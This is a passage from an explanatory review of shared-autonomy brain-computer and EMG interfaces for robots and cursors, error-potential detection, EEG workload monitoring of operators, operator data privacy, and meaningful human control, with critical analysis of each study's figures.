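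cursor velocity = 0.6 × decoded velocity + 0.3 × copilot velocity

Unlike the weights in the sum described earlier, these do not add up to 1, and each side's share of control depends on the speed it commands as well as its weight. Suppose the user's decoded velocity is 4 centimetres per second to the right and the copilot's is 4 centimetres per second upwards. The cursor then moves right at 2.4 centimetres per second and up at 1.2, about 27 degrees off the user's course. Neighbouring targets are 45 degrees apart, so the cursor is heading closer to the upper-right target than to the one on the right.

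Because training the copilot with real people would have taken too long, the researchers trained it on a simulated user and rewarded it whenever the cursor got closer to the right target. The simulated user always headed for one of the targets, but took 0.3 to 0.6 seconds to change direction and made random errors while doing so.

With the copilot, the paralysed man hit 3.9 times as many targets per minute and the healthy participants 2.1 times as many, according to Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*, a summary of the published paper. The preprint gave these figures as 4.3 and 2.3. Both he and the healthy participants had a perfect success rate in half of their trial blocks with the copilot.

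The copilot helped mainly at the end of each movement. Participants did not reach the target significantly sooner with it, but the median time they then spent trying to settle on the target fell from 4.74 seconds to 0.05 seconds. This suggests that they largely chose the direction themselves and the copilot held the cursor steady, which is hard to do with a noisy signal. A simpler aid, such as slowing the cursor near every target, might have done much of this without inferring anything, but the experiment did not include one.

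Lee and colleagues write that the copilot inferred the right goal on every successful trial. This is true almost by definition, because the cursor would not have reached the target if the copilot had kept pulling it elsewhere. As they describe the task, only the highlighted target counted, so resting on a wrong one only delayed the participant. On a real screen, resting on the wrong button for half a second might send an unfinished email. Counting how often the cursor settled on a wrong target would better measure how well the copilot infers goals.

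### The robot arm and the 93 per cent

The robot-arm copilot is much simpler. The participant steers the robot's hand over a table in two dimensions, at up to 5 centimetres per second, and the software controls its height. A camera and an object-recognition program find the coloured blocks on the table and the crosses that mark where they belong. The robot picks up a block when the hand comes within 2.54 centimetres of it, and puts the block down when the hand comes within the same distance of a cross. This copilot does not steer or infer which block the participant wants.

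In the first task, participants had to move a named block to a named cross. Without the copilot, they triggered a grasp by keeping the hand inside a circle with a 6-centimetre radius for four seconds. Picking up the wrong block counted as a failure. The published paper's supplement lists the number of successful trials.

| Participant | Without copilot | With copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed man | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 (31%) |
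| First healthy participant | 10 of 32 (31%) | 25 of 32 (78%) |
| Second healthy participant | 3 of 16 (19%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| Third healthy participant | 12 of 32 (38%) | 30 of 32 (94%) |

In the second task, participants had to move four blocks to four crosses in a set order, with the blocks and crosses placed at random. Over seven attempts, the paralysed man got 93 per cent of the blocks (26 of 28) to the right place. His median time was 392 seconds, compared with 136 seconds for the healthy participants.

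The same man with the same copilot scored 31 per cent on the easier task and 93 per cent on the harder one, most likely because the harder task let him correct mistakes by putting a wrong block back or moving a misplaced one. The 93 per cent reflects where the blocks ended up and leaves out the errors along the way. That is a fair measure for sorting blocks, but for a robot that pours hot water or cuts something, the first attempt matters more, so 31 per cent is the more relevant figure.

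The claim that he could not do the task alone also needs some care, because the researchers ran the longer task only with the copilot. The claim rests on his 32 failures at the shorter task, which show that he could not hold the robot's hand steady for four seconds with a decoder that had no "stop" action. "Alone" also means using the EEG cap without the copilot, since his arms worked.

### How much of the success is the user's

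In the first robot task, software that picked one of four blocks and one of four crosses at random would be right about twice in 32 attempts. The paralysed man was right 10 times, so his brain signals must have guided many of the choices. The robot handled the grasping entirely. People with working hands also leave most of the details of a grasp to reflex and habit, so automating them takes few decisions away from the user.

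For the cursor, the division between the user's control and the copilot's is less clear because the copilot affects the direction. A direct test would replace the user's decoded velocity with random noise and count how many targets the copilot reached by itself. Another would ask participants to do something not on the copilot's list, such as stopping halfway between two targets. Lee and colleagues point out that a task with no fixed goals, such as drawing, would need an ordinary BCI without a copilot. Software would then have to recognise when the user has no listed goal, but the copilot was trained with a simulated user who always had one. In Carle Illinois College of Medicine's *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis* (2025), Lee expects more general models to widen what the copilot can infer.

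When the cursor copilot infers the wrong goal, the user has to steer against it. The copilot receives only the decoded movement, so it can't distinguish a run of decoding errors towards the wrong target from a user who wants that target, and it would pull the cursor there in either case. The user can regain control by steering away for long enough to change the copilot's estimate, but has to do so through the same weak signal that caused the problem.

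With the robot arm, the danger is passing too close to the wrong block, because the robot then picks it up without confirmation. The user cannot cancel this and has to carry the block back. An earlier version of the software, which the paralysed man used in four of his seven runs, also took the direction of movement into account when choosing between objects. In two of these runs, the robot came within range of a cross without releasing the block, and in one of them it also picked up a wrong block instead of the right one. Using more evidence about the user's intention had made the robot's behaviour worse in these cases, and the researchers then switched to the simpler rule based on distance alone.

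Lee and colleagues acknowledge that sharing control throughout a task may reduce users' autonomy and frustrate them. They report no questionnaire on workload or participants' sense of control.

### Three levels of autonomy in a kitchen

In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026), 30 healthy people worked in 15 pairs, and each person controlled one of two robots in a simulated kitchen. Each pair had ten minutes to serve each person a particular drink and dish, such as wine and pasta. The task failed if time ran out or a robot delivered a wrong item.

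Participants wore an EEG cap and an eye tracker. The EEG decoder chose between two options on the screen, according to whether the person imagined moving the left or the right hand. Each pair did the task at three levels of autonomy, in random order:

- In assisted teleoperation, people drove the robot by looking at arrows-like zones on the screen. They selected an object by looking at it for three seconds and chose what to do with it by EEG.
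- In shared autonomy, people looked at a destination and the robot drove there by itself. They still selected objects by eye and actions by EEG.
- In full automation, people chose a drink and a dish from pictures by EEG, and the robot did the rest.

At the first two levels, one robot could fetch only food and the other only drinks, so partners had to lend each other control. Full automation removed this cooperation.

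| | Assisted teleoperation | Shared autonomy | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 2 of 15 (13%) | 12 of 15 (80%) | 10 of 15 (67%) |
| Ran out of time | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Other failures | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Average completion time | 483 s | 425 s | 151 s |
| Average time spent giving commands | 250 s | 143 s | 17 s |

Under the task's rules, the "other failures" must have been wrong items. Full automation was by far the fastest and never ran out of time, but it delivered the most wrong items. Douglas and colleagues conclude that shared autonomy was more reliable than full automation, but the experiment does not show this, because the difference was two pairs out of 15 and was not significant. Shared autonomy and full automation were both significantly better than assisted teleoperation.

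Besides how much the robot did, the three levels differed in how they handled failed grasps and how users chose food. When a grasp failed, people using assisted teleoperation had to repeat their commands. In shared autonomy, the robot tried once more by itself, and in full automation it kept trying. Robots in full automation failed at 21 of 133 grasping and placing attempts, but users did not have to intervene. In full automation, users also chose food through the EEG decoder, the least accurate part of the system, instead of with their eyes. Douglas and colleagues point out that full automation might have done better with selection by eye.

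### The jaw clench

In tests before the task, the EEG decoder was 59 per cent accurate, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Because its accuracy was low, people could correct its choices by clenching their jaw, which an electrode on the jaw muscle detected. Whichever of the two options the decoder picked turned blue. If the person clenched their jaw while it was blue, it turned red and the robot carried out the other option. The software recognised clenches with 96 per cent accuracy.

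Suppose people always clench when the decoder is wrong and never when it is right. If p is the decoder's accuracy and q is the accuracy of clench detection, then the share of choices that end up right is

p × q + (1 − p) × q = q

The decoder's accuracy cancels out of the formula. With q at 96 per cent, people would get the right option 96 per cent of the time even if a coin toss replaced the EEG signal. A decoder accuracy of 59 per cent would reduce the number of clenches needed per 100 choices from 50 to 41.

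The results for full automation are roughly in line with this. Each pair chose two drinks and two dishes. If the decoder were right 59 per cent of the time and nobody corrected it, all four choices would be right in only 12 per cent of tasks. At 96 per cent accuracy per choice, all four would be right in 85 per cent of tasks. The observed 67 per cent corresponds to about 90 per cent accuracy per choice, so people probably corrected most of the decoder's mistakes but missed some. The decoder may also have been more accurate during the task than before it, because it acted only after giving the same answer three times in a row.

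Requiring a jaw clench is a problem for the system's intended users, because amyotrophic lateral sclerosis can weaken the jaw as well as the limbs. Someone who can still clench reliably could choose between options that way without the decoder, while someone who cannot would have to rely on a decoder that is wrong 40% of the time. Software that checks decoded commands automatically, for instance by detecting the brain's response to a mistake, would remove the need for a clench.

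The "cancel" clench only swaps one option for the other, so a person who wants neither cannot reject both. It also works only before the robot starts to act. For a robot near people, the ability to stop a movement already under way would matter more.

Shared autonomy also hid the decoder's errors. People picked the object by eye, so a decoding error could not select the wrong dish. It could only choose the wrong action, and the software ignored commands that made no sense, such as putting down a plate the robot was not holding. Shared autonomy had the highest success rate, but it was also the level at which the brain signal decided the least. In full automation, the brain signal decided which food arrived, and no later step could catch an error.

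Douglas and colleagues also tried two other decoding methods on the recorded data. Neither was better on average, but choosing the best of the three for each person gave significantly higher accuracy than using the original method for everyone. This selection could not have lowered accuracy on the same data, because the original method was one of the three. Testing each person's chosen method on new data would show whether the gain is real.

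### Workload, usability and the sense of agency

Participants reported significantly less workload on the NASA-TLX with full automation than with shared autonomy or assisted teleoperation, which did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.33). On a ten-item usability questionnaire, full automation scored highest, followed by shared autonomy and then assisted teleoperation, and all the differences were significant. *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities*, an editorial in the same journal, presents the study as evidence that more autonomy reduces workload, but the study found a significant reduction only with full automation.

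The sense of agency is the feeling of causing an action and its result. Douglas and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by Berberian and colleagues in which this feeling weakened as automation increased. They also cite a 2025 study by Collier and colleagues in which more help from a robot made people more successful but feel less in control. Douglas and colleagues' own questionnaire gave two scores, one for feeling in control and one for feeling helpless.

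The level of autonomy had a significant overall effect on feeling in control (p = 0.046), but no two of the three levels differed significantly. This can happen because the pairwise comparisons use a stricter threshold to account for there being three of them. The largest difference was that people felt more in control under shared autonomy than under full automation (p = 0.065). The level had no significant effect on feeling helpless (p = 0.60). The results are therefore weak evidence that full automation reduces the sense of agency.

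Douglas and colleagues also write in their introduction that assisted teleoperation was significantly worse for the sense of agency, but their comparisons do not support this (p = 0.92 against shared autonomy and p = 0.34 against full automation). Still, the level with the most manual control did not make people feel most in control. Only two of 15 pairs finished the task at that level, and people may not feel in control when their commands do not produce the result they intended. Farhadi and colleagues similarly write that help under shared autonomy feels like an extension of the user's will if the software infers the goal correctly and like a conflict if it does not.

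A questionnaire cannot measure how much a person decided. In full automation, each person chose one of two drinks and one of two dishes. Someone who wanted pasta and got it may have felt fully in control, despite having no way to ask for a smaller portion or for the drink first. The healthy participants could cook for themselves at home, but people who depend on a robot for every meal may care more about the choices that full automation removes, or may be glad to be spared the effort. Participants disagreed about this when asked, and several wanted to be able to intervene in full automation.

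### Looking away as a command

In *An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Dossa and colleagues (2026) tested a later system from the same company on a real robot arm rather than in simulation. Eighteen healthy participants wore a headset that displayed labels over the real room. Participants looked at an object for three seconds, then imagined pushing with the left arm for "Place" or pulling with the right for "Use". A general-purpose AI model, which the researchers had trained further on about 90 minutes of demonstrations, generated the robot's movements. The participants had the robot bring them a drink, put a spoon in a drawer and put a plate in an oven.

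The robot succeeded at every step except putting down the mug, where it failed in 2 of 20 attempts. These figures count a step as successful if the robot carried out the command it received, even if the person had meant a different one. The decoder was 70 per cent accurate in calibration and 86 per cent accurate during the tasks, but the second figure includes corrections people made with their eyes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that eye tracking could have handled all the input. They kept the brain signals to spread the effort across several channels, but did not test whether this helped. Participants rated usability at 76.9 out of 100, which counts as good.

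Correcting the robot by looking away carries a risk. Looking away cancels a selection before the decoder has chosen an action, but for five seconds afterwards it makes the robot do the opposite action. A person who has told the robot to put down a mug of hot coffee might glance at the door when someone comes in, and the robot would bring the mug toward their face. Software limits how close the arm can get, but people naturally look away when distracted, so doing so should not make the robot move. It would be safer if looking away paused the robot.

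### Help that waits for the user

*Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (Yang, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) used muscle signals in place of brain signals. Electromyography (EMG) records the electrical activity of muscles, which a paralysed person may still produce when trying to move, even if the movement is too weak to see. A 39-year-old man with a complete spinal cord injury in the neck wore a sleeve with 128 electrodes on each forearm and used a wheeled robot in his home for 12 days. He did 11 tasks, including drinking from a cup and photographing his aquarium. The software recognised his intended gestures with 91 per cent accuracy on the left and 98 per cent on the right. He switched modes by voice.

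The robot's shared autonomy gives the user priority. When he sends the robot to another room, the software plans the route, but the robot follows it only while he makes the "forward" gesture. If he relaxes, it stops. If he turns against the planned route, his turn takes precedence, and a "backward" gesture overrides the plan completely. The UCLA cursor copilot, by contrast, adds its own velocity whether or not the user is trying to move.

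Fetching a drink from the kitchen took 738 seconds in one attempt under manual control and an average of 517 seconds in two attempts with help from the software. Practice may explain some of the difference, because the help was introduced late in the study, after the man had practiced for days. On the cup task, practice alone cut the time by about 33 seconds a day. The software's help did make times on the cup task more consistent.

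The software made errors with the man's own household objects. It mistook a two-coloured cup for its lid, which made the task take about 75 seconds longer than doing it manually. He learned to ask for "cup with lid" instead of "cup" and to place things where the camera could see them. Such a mistake is easy to notice because the robot starts to line up with the wrong object, and the software left the approach and grasp to him. The robot's collision sensor covered only its base, and a steering error once caused the arm to touch his torso, without hurting him. A researcher stayed nearby throughout to stop the robot if needed.

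Giving the user the final decision worked here because the software could read his gestures reliably. With the decoder from the kitchen experiment, which was 59 per cent accurate, the same rule would let wrong commands override a correct plan about four times in ten. A designer with such a weak signal can either let the software decide more and limit users to a short list of choices, or use a better signal, such as eye movements, for the important decisions. Douglas and colleagues did the first in full automation and the second in shared autonomy, and the brain signal contributed little to control in either case.

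## Brain signals for catching robot errors and monitoring operators

In the kitchen experiment, people had to clench their jaw to correct the decoder. A person who sees a robot make a mistake involuntarily produces a brain response, and software that detects this response could correct the robot. Other passive BCIs estimate how busy or alert an operator is and adjust the level of automation to match. The software has to interpret changes in brain activity and choose a response.

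### The error-related potential

The error-related potential is a brain response to noticing a mistake. EEG electrodes over the middle of the head record it as a brief dip in voltage, a brief peak and then a longer dip. In *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals*, Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues measured the first dip about 250 milliseconds after a robot began to move the wrong way. The response also occurs when people watch someone else make a mistake. According to *Brain Responses During Robot-Error Observation* (2017), however, most of the research concerns people's own faulty movements.

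The brain's response to errors is appealing because users don't have to learn to produce it. Motor imagery, by contrast, takes practice, and flicker systems occupy the eyes. A 2025 thesis from the University of Texas at Austin treats the response both as a sign that someone has perceived an error and as a possible control signal.

The brain response shows only that something seemed wrong, not which of the robot's actions was at fault or what the robot should do instead. It also depends on the operator noticing the error, so it offers little help with the out-of-the-loop problem.

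The operator may also be wrong. If a drone swerves around a power line the operator hasn't seen, the operator may think the drone is making a mistake, and software that acted on the brain signal would cancel the swerve.

### A robot that switched targets

In the 2017 experiment by Salazar-Gomez and colleagues at MIT and Boston University, a person wearing an EEG cap sat half a metre from an industrial robot with two targets in front of it. A light showed the person which target was correct. The robot then moved its arm sideways towards one target, and software collected 800 milliseconds of EEG. Checking the signal for an error response took another 10 to 30 milliseconds. If there was one, the robot switched to the other target.

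Twelve people took part, none of them trained for the task. Seven only watched the robot, while brain signals from the other five controlled it. The researchers excluded one of these five, who had been meditating during the task. The software learned each person's signals from 50 trials.

Sometimes the software misread the signal and the robot did the opposite of what the watcher wanted. This produced a second error response, about twice as large as the first and more consistent from person to person. The table shows how accurately software detected both kinds of response in recordings, compared with its accuracy on shuffled labels.

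| What the software had to detect | Accuracy | With shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first move, watcher's EEG controlling the robot | 64% | 56% |
| Wrong first move, watcher with no control | 65% | 59% |
| Robot disobeying the watcher, all cases | 74% | 58% |
| Robot leaving the correct target after a false alarm | 87% | 58% |
| Robot keeping to the wrong target after a missed error | 83% | 73% |

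The software is less accurate in live use because it has less data to learn from, but even its 64 per cent accuracy on recordings was too low to improve the robot's choices. With two targets, the robot ends up at the correct one only if the software judges its first move correctly, so it would choose correctly 64 per cent of the time. The researchers had programmed the robot to choose correctly 70 per cent of the time without any input from the watcher.

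This was partly because the researchers set the software to treat a missed error as worse than a false alarm, since a missed error could injure someone. That makes sense for a robot that stops when it detects an error, but in this task a false alarm sent the robot to the wrong target, which was just as bad as a miss.

The table suggests that the robot would have chosen correctly 74 per cent of the time, a small improvement on 70 per cent, if it could have switched its choice again after acting against the watcher's judgment. Salazar-Gomez and colleagues did not test this live.

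### Errors without a starting signal

The robot's arm rested on a switch that opened the moment the arm moved, so the software could look for an error response at exactly the right time. Most mistakes have no such marker. For example, a drone may drift off course for several seconds before its operator notices.

Later researchers have tried to remove the need for a marker. *Online asynchronous detection of error-related potentials* (2020) describes live, marker-free detection in people with a spinal cord injury. The method uses a generic classifier, which could spare users a long calibration. *Continuous ErrP detections during multimodal human-robot interaction* (2022) describes continuous detection while a person works with a robot.

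In *Characterizing Expectation Mismatch in a Brain-Controlled Upper-Body Rehabilitation Exoskeleton*, people used motor imagery to move a robotic frame attached to their upper body. Software detected mismatches between their intentions and the frame's movements with an average score of 0.77. The score is the probability that the software ranks a randomly chosen error above a randomly chosen correct action, and guessing would score 0.5. The software did not need data from the person it was tested on. The comparable score for the first error response in the 2017 experiment, calculated from recordings, was 0.65. The tasks differed, and people controlling a robot themselves may react more strongly when it doesn't follow their commands, as the 2017 results suggest.

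### Formal rules for the robot's response

Hemanth Manjunatha at Oklahoma State University is developing a system for people who control robots remotely in places such as nuclear sites. *OSU research uses brain signals to improve robot decision-making* (Oklahoma State University, 2026) describes software that can slow the robot, stop it or return control to the operator when it detects an error response in the operator's brain activity. The decoder first learns general patterns of brain activity and then adapts to each new user.

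The rules for the robot's behaviour are in Signal Temporal Logic, a formal language for stating what must be true of measured quantities and when. A rule might be:

always: if an error response is detected, then within 0.2 seconds, arm speed < 5 cm/s

Software can check the robot's planned movements against such a rule before the robot carries them out. The rule applies only after the decoder detects an error response, so if the decoder misses one, the robot can follow the rule and still crash.

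As Manjunatha argues, the brain reacts to an error faster than the hand can move to correct it, but software needs time to recognise the reaction. The 2017 system took at least 810 milliseconds, during which an arm moving at half a metre per second travels about 40 centimetres. A person with a finger already on a stop button might well be faster. *NOIR* (2023), a system for controlling household robots by EEG, lets users interrupt the robot by clenching their muscles, with a delay of 500 milliseconds. An experiment comparing error responses with a stop button would show whether the brain signal saves time. Oklahoma State University has not yet reported performance results.

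### When most alarms are false

Suppose a robot carries out 1,000 actions and gets 20 of them wrong. A detector is right 80 per cent of the time, both when the robot makes a mistake and when it doesn't. It catches 16 of the 20 errors and misses 4. It also raises an alarm on 20 per cent of the 980 correct actions, which makes 196 false alarms. Of the 212 alarms, 16 are real, or about 1 in 13. In general,

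share of alarms that are real = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of actions that are wrong, s is the share of errors the detector catches, and f is the share of correct actions it flags as errors. The same detector looks much better in an experiment because errors are common there.

| Wrong actions per 1,000 | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
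| 300, as in the 2017 experiment | 240 | 140 | 63% |
| 20 | 16 | 196 | 8% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 200 | 0.4% |

When a robot makes fewer errors, an alarm is less likely to indicate a real one. This is awkward for designers, because people are most likely to stop paying attention to a robot that rarely fails.

With 20 errors per 1,000 actions, the robot would stop automatically about once every five actions. There would be about 12 false stops for each error caught, so the detector is worthwhile only if preventing an error is worth more than 12 unnecessary stops. This may be true for a robot that handles radioactive waste, but probably not for one that sorts parcels. The calculation also assumes that operators check the robot carefully at every stop. After a dozen false alarms, they may restart it without looking and let a real error go ahead.

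Handing back control would give the operator 212 take-overs per 1,000 actions, nearly all of them unnecessary. Slowing the robot is much less disruptive, so a designer could slow it on weak evidence of an error and stop it only on strong evidence.

Another option is to set a higher threshold. If the detector still caught 16 errors, it could raise only 16 false alarms for half its alarms to be real, so it would have to classify 98.4 per cent of correct actions correctly. None of the detectors described above comes close to that. A designer could also require two detections in a row before raising an alarm. If the detector's mistakes were independent, this would cut the false alarms to 39 but catch only 13 errors. They probably wouldn't be, because an operator surprised by an odd but correct movement is likely to stay surprised.

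### Checking commands before the robot acts

Error responses can reveal a mistake only after the robot has started to make it. *Gated Uncertainty-Aware Runtime Dual Invariants for Neural Signal-Controlled Robotics* (Kim and Parker Jones, 2025) presents GUARDIAN, a system that checks each decoded command before the robot carries it out. Its users control a robot by motor imagery. They imagine moving the left hand for "grasp", the right hand for "release", the feet for "move" and the tongue for "rotate".

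The robot stays still if a command fails any of six checks. Three concern the signal, and a command fails these if the decoder is too uncertain, if activity at the frequencies typical of muscles is unusually strong, or if the decoder has changed its choice three or more times in the last tenth of a second. The other three concern the action, and test whether the object is within reach, whether the robot's position is safe, and whether the step is possible from the current state. For example, a robot already holding a cup cannot grasp another one.

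Kim and Parker Jones tested this on recordings of nine people, with no robot or live user. Their four decoders were right on only 27 to 46 per cent of trials, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The system correctly decided whether to stop or allow a command 94 to 97 per cent of the time, which they call its safety rate. It also halted 52 to 71 per cent of trials.

The safety rate does not measure how many of the commands that reach the robot are correct. The published figures imply that, with the best decoder, the system let through about 48 per cent of commands, and about 8 per cent of these were wrong. With the other three decoders, 8 to 10 per cent of the commands let through were wrong. This is a large improvement on the 54 to 73 per cent that would have been wrong without the checks, but one error in every 10 to 13 actions is still too many for a robot that serves hot drinks.

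There are also reasons to doubt the results. The decoders' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. With a confidence threshold alone, Kim and Parker Jones achieved best safety rates of 57 to 70 per cent, while a system that halted every command would score 54 to 73 per cent. Removing the checks on the action lowered the safety rate by only 2 to 3 points, so most of the gain must come from the signal checks, which seem poorly suited to producing it.

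The published settings also conflict with the results for one decoder. To correct for overconfidence, the software averages the decoder's probabilities with equal probabilities for all four actions. Even if the decoder is completely certain of "grasp", the average gives 62.5 per cent to "grasp" and 12.5 per cent to each of the others. The uncertainty, on a scale from 0 to 1, is therefore never below 0.77, and the system halts at 0.75 or above. It should have halted every command from this decoder, but Kim and Parker Jones report that it halted 68 per cent. Their code is public, so other researchers can check which settings they used.

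Even if the safety rate is right, frequent halts would make the robot slow to use. Kim reported in a talk, *Safe & Intelligent Brain-Robot Interfaces*, that tasks with the first version of NOIR took 20.3 minutes on average, with about 80 per cent of that time spent on the user's decisions and the decoding. Kim and Parker Jones also define halting as safe whatever the robot is doing, but refusing an uncertain "release" command would be dangerous if the robot were gripping someone's fingers.

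### Changing the automation when workload changes

Passive BCIs can also estimate an operator's state over minutes. As a task gets harder, EEG activity typically increases in the theta band (roughly 4–8 cycles per second) over the front of the head and decreases in the alpha band (roughly 8–12) further back. Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, used these changes to turn on automated help for air traffic controllers.

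Twelve air traffic control students near the end of their training in Toulouse handled simulated traffic while wearing nine electrodes. The software first learned to recognize each student's low and high workload from three minutes of easy traffic and three of hard. Whenever its workload estimate then rose above a threshold, the radar screen showed only critical alerts, highlighted the aircraft calling on the radio, marked possible collisions with an animated box and hid aircraft that would not enter the controller's sector.

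Each student worked through two 15-minute scenarios, one with this help available and one without. The help came on mostly during the hard traffic and lowered their workload. It stayed off when workload was low, as intended, because too little work can also harm performance.

The comparison shows that help was better than no help, but not that EEG was a good way to decide when to provide it, because the researchers did not test help that was always on or help that students turned on themselves. The researchers made the task harder by adding traffic, so a computer could also have decided when to help by counting the aircraft on the screen. The easy traffic always came first in each scenario, so a signal that simply rose with time or tiredness would also have turned the help on mostly at the right moments.

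Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019) took the reverse approach in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, giving operators more work when they seemed to be losing focus. Fourteen professional controllers supervised a highly automated simulation in which they rarely had to intervene. When EEG and eye tracking indicated that their vigilance had dropped, the software lowered the level of automation, so they had to do more by hand, such as accepting aircraft into their sector. Long periods of high automation reduced their vigilance, and the system kept them more involved. The EEG could not be the only evidence that the changes worked, because it also triggered them, but performance measures and the controllers' own ratings agreed with it.

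This is the most direct attempt to use brain signals against the out-of-the-loop problem. However, it risks giving controllers extra work when their attention has lapsed and they are least ready for it.

Overload can also be mistaken for boredom, because theta activity tends to rise both when a task gets harder and when a person becomes drowsy. Alpha activity helps separate overload from drowsiness, because it typically falls as the task gets harder and rises as the person gets drowsy. Software that mixed up the two might give an overloaded controller more to do, or hide aircraft from a drowsy one.

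An assistant can also adapt by choosing when to speak. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Robotic Cognitive Alignment Enabled by Non-Invasive Consumer Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a proof of concept from Google Research, uses a consumer EEG device to hold back an AI agent's spoken messages while the user's workload is high. A drone supervisor would still need to receive some messages at those times, because workload is often highest when something is going wrong.

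### An Army test of forced and voluntary hand-offs

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) tested what should happen once a system has classified a pilot as overloaded. Twenty-four U.S. Army aviators, averaging about 2,590 flight hours, did four tasks at once in a simple simulation: watching warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a moving circle on a target and managing fuel.

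A computer model estimated workload from the combination of tasks under way, and the software took over a task when the estimate was too high and returned one when it was too low. The researchers used a model instead of brain or body signals because they consider real-time control by physiological signals technically infeasible at present. They recorded heartbeat, pupil size and eye movements only to measure the results, and did not use EEG.

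The model could make estimates five seconds ahead because it had the simulation's script. It also gave every aviator the same estimate for the same tasks, whether or not they were tired. Detecting these differences is the main reason to want a brain signal, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether one would work.

Each aviator completed four ten-minute sessions. In some sessions, the software switched the automation by itself (forced), and in others it only suggested a change that the aviator could accept or ignore (voluntary). In half the sessions, an extra panel showed the workload estimate and the thresholds for switching. The first three rows of the table show SAGAT scores between 0 and 1.

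| Average | No panel, forced | No panel, voluntary | Panel, forced | Panel, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| NASA-TLX workload | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

Aviators understood the situation better when they made the switch themselves (p < 0.001). Similarly, Arie and colleagues had found that people who decided when to take over from a robot reported better awareness. But one of the comprehension questions asked which tasks had been automated in the previous round, so part of the gain may come from aviators remembering their own switches. Aviators also had lower perception scores when they switched voluntarily (p = 0.02).

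Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding the panel by default, concluding that it raised workload and weakened projection (predicting what will happen next). But on average, aviators made much better predictions with the panel, multitasked more efficiently, and rated their workload about the same. The researchers had combined ten measures of each quality into a few statistical components before testing them. The sign of such a component is arbitrary, so they may have read the direction of the effect backwards. Their recommendation is therefore unreliable until someone resolves this conflict.

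The recommendation to ask aviators before switching the automation has better support, and it also makes sense when the brain signal is unreliable. If software misreads an operator's workload, a mistaken suggestion distracts the operator only briefly, but after an automatic switch the operator has to notice the change and undo it.

### Who sees the operator's mental data

Employers and armed forces are already interested in this kind of monitoring. Sternstein reports in *AI-powered military neurotech* (2026) that the U.S. Air Force has a $1.2 million project with the start-up Neurable to study whether headphones fitted with electrodes can track service members' cognitive fitness. Some scientists told Sternstein that the ability to monitor a person's mental state may be growing faster than the ability to protect the data from misuse. In November 2026, China's Air Force Medical University hosted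 a summit featuring a pilot training system. The system uses eye tracking and physiological data to monitor pilots' attention, workload and stress, and it scores their performance automatically (Global Times, *New BCI and neuromodulation technologies help military pilots combat mental fatigue*, 2026).

How much a system reveals about an operator depends on what it stores. A system like that of Aricò and colleagues only needs to signal to the radar screen whether workload is above the threshold. The raw EEG is much more sensitive, because someone could later analyse it for other purposes, such as looking for signs of illness. A log of error responses would also be sensitive, because it would record each moment when an operator seemed to think the machine was wrong, including times when they chose to say nothing.

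Employers could also trust the estimates too much. Suppose the operator is dangerously tired in 20 of 1,000 shifts, and the detector is right 80 per cent of the time whether or not the operator is tired. As with the robot's errors, most alarms would be false. The detector would flag 196 shifts in which the operator was fit to work and 16 in which the operator was not. Using these alarms to suggest a break might be acceptable, but using them to discipline or dismiss someone would usually be unjust.

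To protect operators, the software can process the EEG on the headset, pass on only the decision and delete the recording. Employers can keep the estimates out of personnel files. Operators can also have the right to refuse monitoring, though this right is of little use to a soldier under orders or an employee who fears losing a job.

A drawback of deleting the recordings is that investigators may need them after an accident to find out whether the detector or the operator failed. Kim and Parker Jones present a traceable record from brain signal to robot action as an advantage of their system. A compromise would be to store each decision and the check that caused it, but keep the raw signal only briefly unless there is an accident.

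The Army's model avoids most of the problem because it estimates workload from the tasks under way and needs no data from the operator's body. It does not account for differences between people, but an employer who wants to record brain activity should first have to show that the recordings predict errors better than such a model does.

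## What meaningful human control asks of an interface

An interface can help an operator perform well without giving that person meaningful control. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Campaign groups such as Article 36 argued that people, not computers, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, and so remain responsible for them. Many scholars and policymakers accepted the principle, but without a detailed theory behind it, engineers could not tell what to build.

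### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two necessary conditions for such control. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant people's moral reasons and to the relevant facts in its environment. The tracing condition requires that its actions can be traced back to at least one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it.

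Both conditions adapt a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to strong reasons for acting differently, and if that process is their own. Someone with agoraphobia may see a good reason to go out and help a person in the street, but the phobia stops them from acting on it.

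For tracking, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also borrow from Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, in which a belief has to vary with the facts. If a weapon checks for children near a target, tracking requires that:

- if children were present, the system would detect them;
- if no children were present, the system would not report any.

These statements are about situations that have not happened, so a good record does not establish them. Image-recognition software once learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of most wolf pictures, so it would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf. Tracking does not require perfection, but someone has to decide how reliable the system must be for a given use.

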